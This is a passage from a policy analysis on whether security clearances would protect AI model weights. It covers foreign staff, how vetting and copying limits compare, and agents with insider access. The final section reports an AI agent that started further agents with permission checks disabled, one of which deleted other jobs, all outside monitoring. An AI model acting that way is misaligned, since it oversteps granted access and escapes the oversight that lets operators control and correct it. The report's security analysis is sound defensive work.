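The government would often be unable to explain its answer without exposing a source. The lab would then have to bar an employee over an accusation that nobody at the lab could examine. Someone who loses a clearance normally gets an appeal and a statement of reasons, even if officials leave out the classified parts. A private system that used government warnings would need something similar. Temporarily moving the employee to work away from the weights, on full pay, would be a fairer first response than dismissal.

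### The cost for foreign staff

The government gives clearances only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. AI labs hire researchers from all over the world, so this rule would probably harm them more than any other part of the clearance system.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. It lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order, but the department could still impose similar controls on a future model.

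Federal law limits a lab's ability to exclude foreign staff by its own choice. Employers generally may not reject citizens, refugees or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, and may not discriminate by national origin. Exceptions apply where a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. Classification could therefore require a lab to exclude people it would otherwise be forbidden to exclude.

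How much a clearance requirement would disrupt a lab depends on who needs a clearance. If only the 20 or so people allowed to copy the weights under RAND's SL3 needed one, a large lab could fill those jobs with cleared citizens and let everyone else use the model through an interface. The lab would lose some time waiting for the clearances, but it would keep its researchers.

Research secrets are far harder to protect with clearances, because the people who would need the clearances are inventing the secrets. Excluding a foreign researcher from the secrets means excluding that person from the work. Some of those excluded would move to a lab in another country, taking their skills and everything they remembered about their last project.

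A serious argument for a citizens-only rule is that a hostile government can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, which may work on someone who would never take a bribe. But many US citizens also have family abroad, and many foreign researchers have none in a hostile country. The leaks can't show how much a citizenship rule would help. Almost everyone involved was a citizen because the government clears almost nobody else, so there is no comparison group.

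A citizenship rule might therefore be tolerable if it covered only the people who can copy the weights. Extending it to a whole lab would certainly damage research, and nobody has measured the benefit.

### Whether a clearance is the missing piece

The fact that Manning, Snowden, Winner, Teixeira, Martin and Schulte all held clearances doesn't show that clearances don't work. Only cleared people had access to the material, so anyone who leaked it would have had a clearance. To judge the effect of clearances, we would need to know how often uncleared people leak when they have the same access, and the government doesn't test this.

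Vetting can reduce the risk of theft even if a later study finds that every thief passed it. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 would eventually steal the weights, and that screening rejects four out of five such people but also one honest applicant in twenty. Out of 1,000 applicants, the lab would turn away about 50 honest ones, and the share of future thieves among those who pass would fall to about 1 in 4,700, nearly a fivefold improvement.

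The leak rates earlier in this report are for people who had passed government vetting, so a lab with weaker checks should expect a higher rate. With 50 people, five years, and the middle rate multiplied by 100, the chance of at least one theft was about 6 percent. If clearances cut the rate fivefold, the chance for the same team without clearances would be about 27 percent.

Without clearances, copying limits that stopped nine attempts in ten would bring this down to about 3 percent, half the figure for a cleared team that could copy freely. A team with both would face about 0.6 percent. The inputs are guesses, and private vetting surely achieves some of the fivefold cut credited to clearances already, so the real gap between cleared and uncleared teams is probably smaller. The ranking of the two measures would reverse only if clearances stopped a larger share of thefts than the copying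 limits did.

Advocates of clearances usually propose combining them with other safeguards. ClearanceJobs, which writes for people who have or want clearances, describes a hypothetical government program in which cleared engineers would be "the gatekeepers of national security-grade AI," alongside segmented networks, audits and behavioral monitoring. Nevo likewise lists personnel security as one need among several, after hardware and software.

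People also change after vetting, as Manning and Schulte did. The useful response is to limit their access quickly, which a lab can do without the government's help.

Clearances are most likely to fill a gap at a lab whose copying controls already work. A foreign intelligence service could still place or recruit someone who maintains those controls, and the government might have relevant information about that person. At a lab where one engineer can take the weights file, clearing that engineer would help, but it wouldn't make the file any harder to take.

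### AI agents with an insider's access

Labs now also give AI agents access, and no clearance covers these programs, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent has no bank records, relatives or fear of prison, so almost no stage of vetting applies to it. Anthropic's August 2026 report, as recounted by ai.rud.is, describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of this activity, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. A count of people with access to the weights would have missed these agents.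 An assessor should ask for a list of every agent that can reach the weights, the person responsible for each, and proof that no agent can give itself or another agent more access than that person has.
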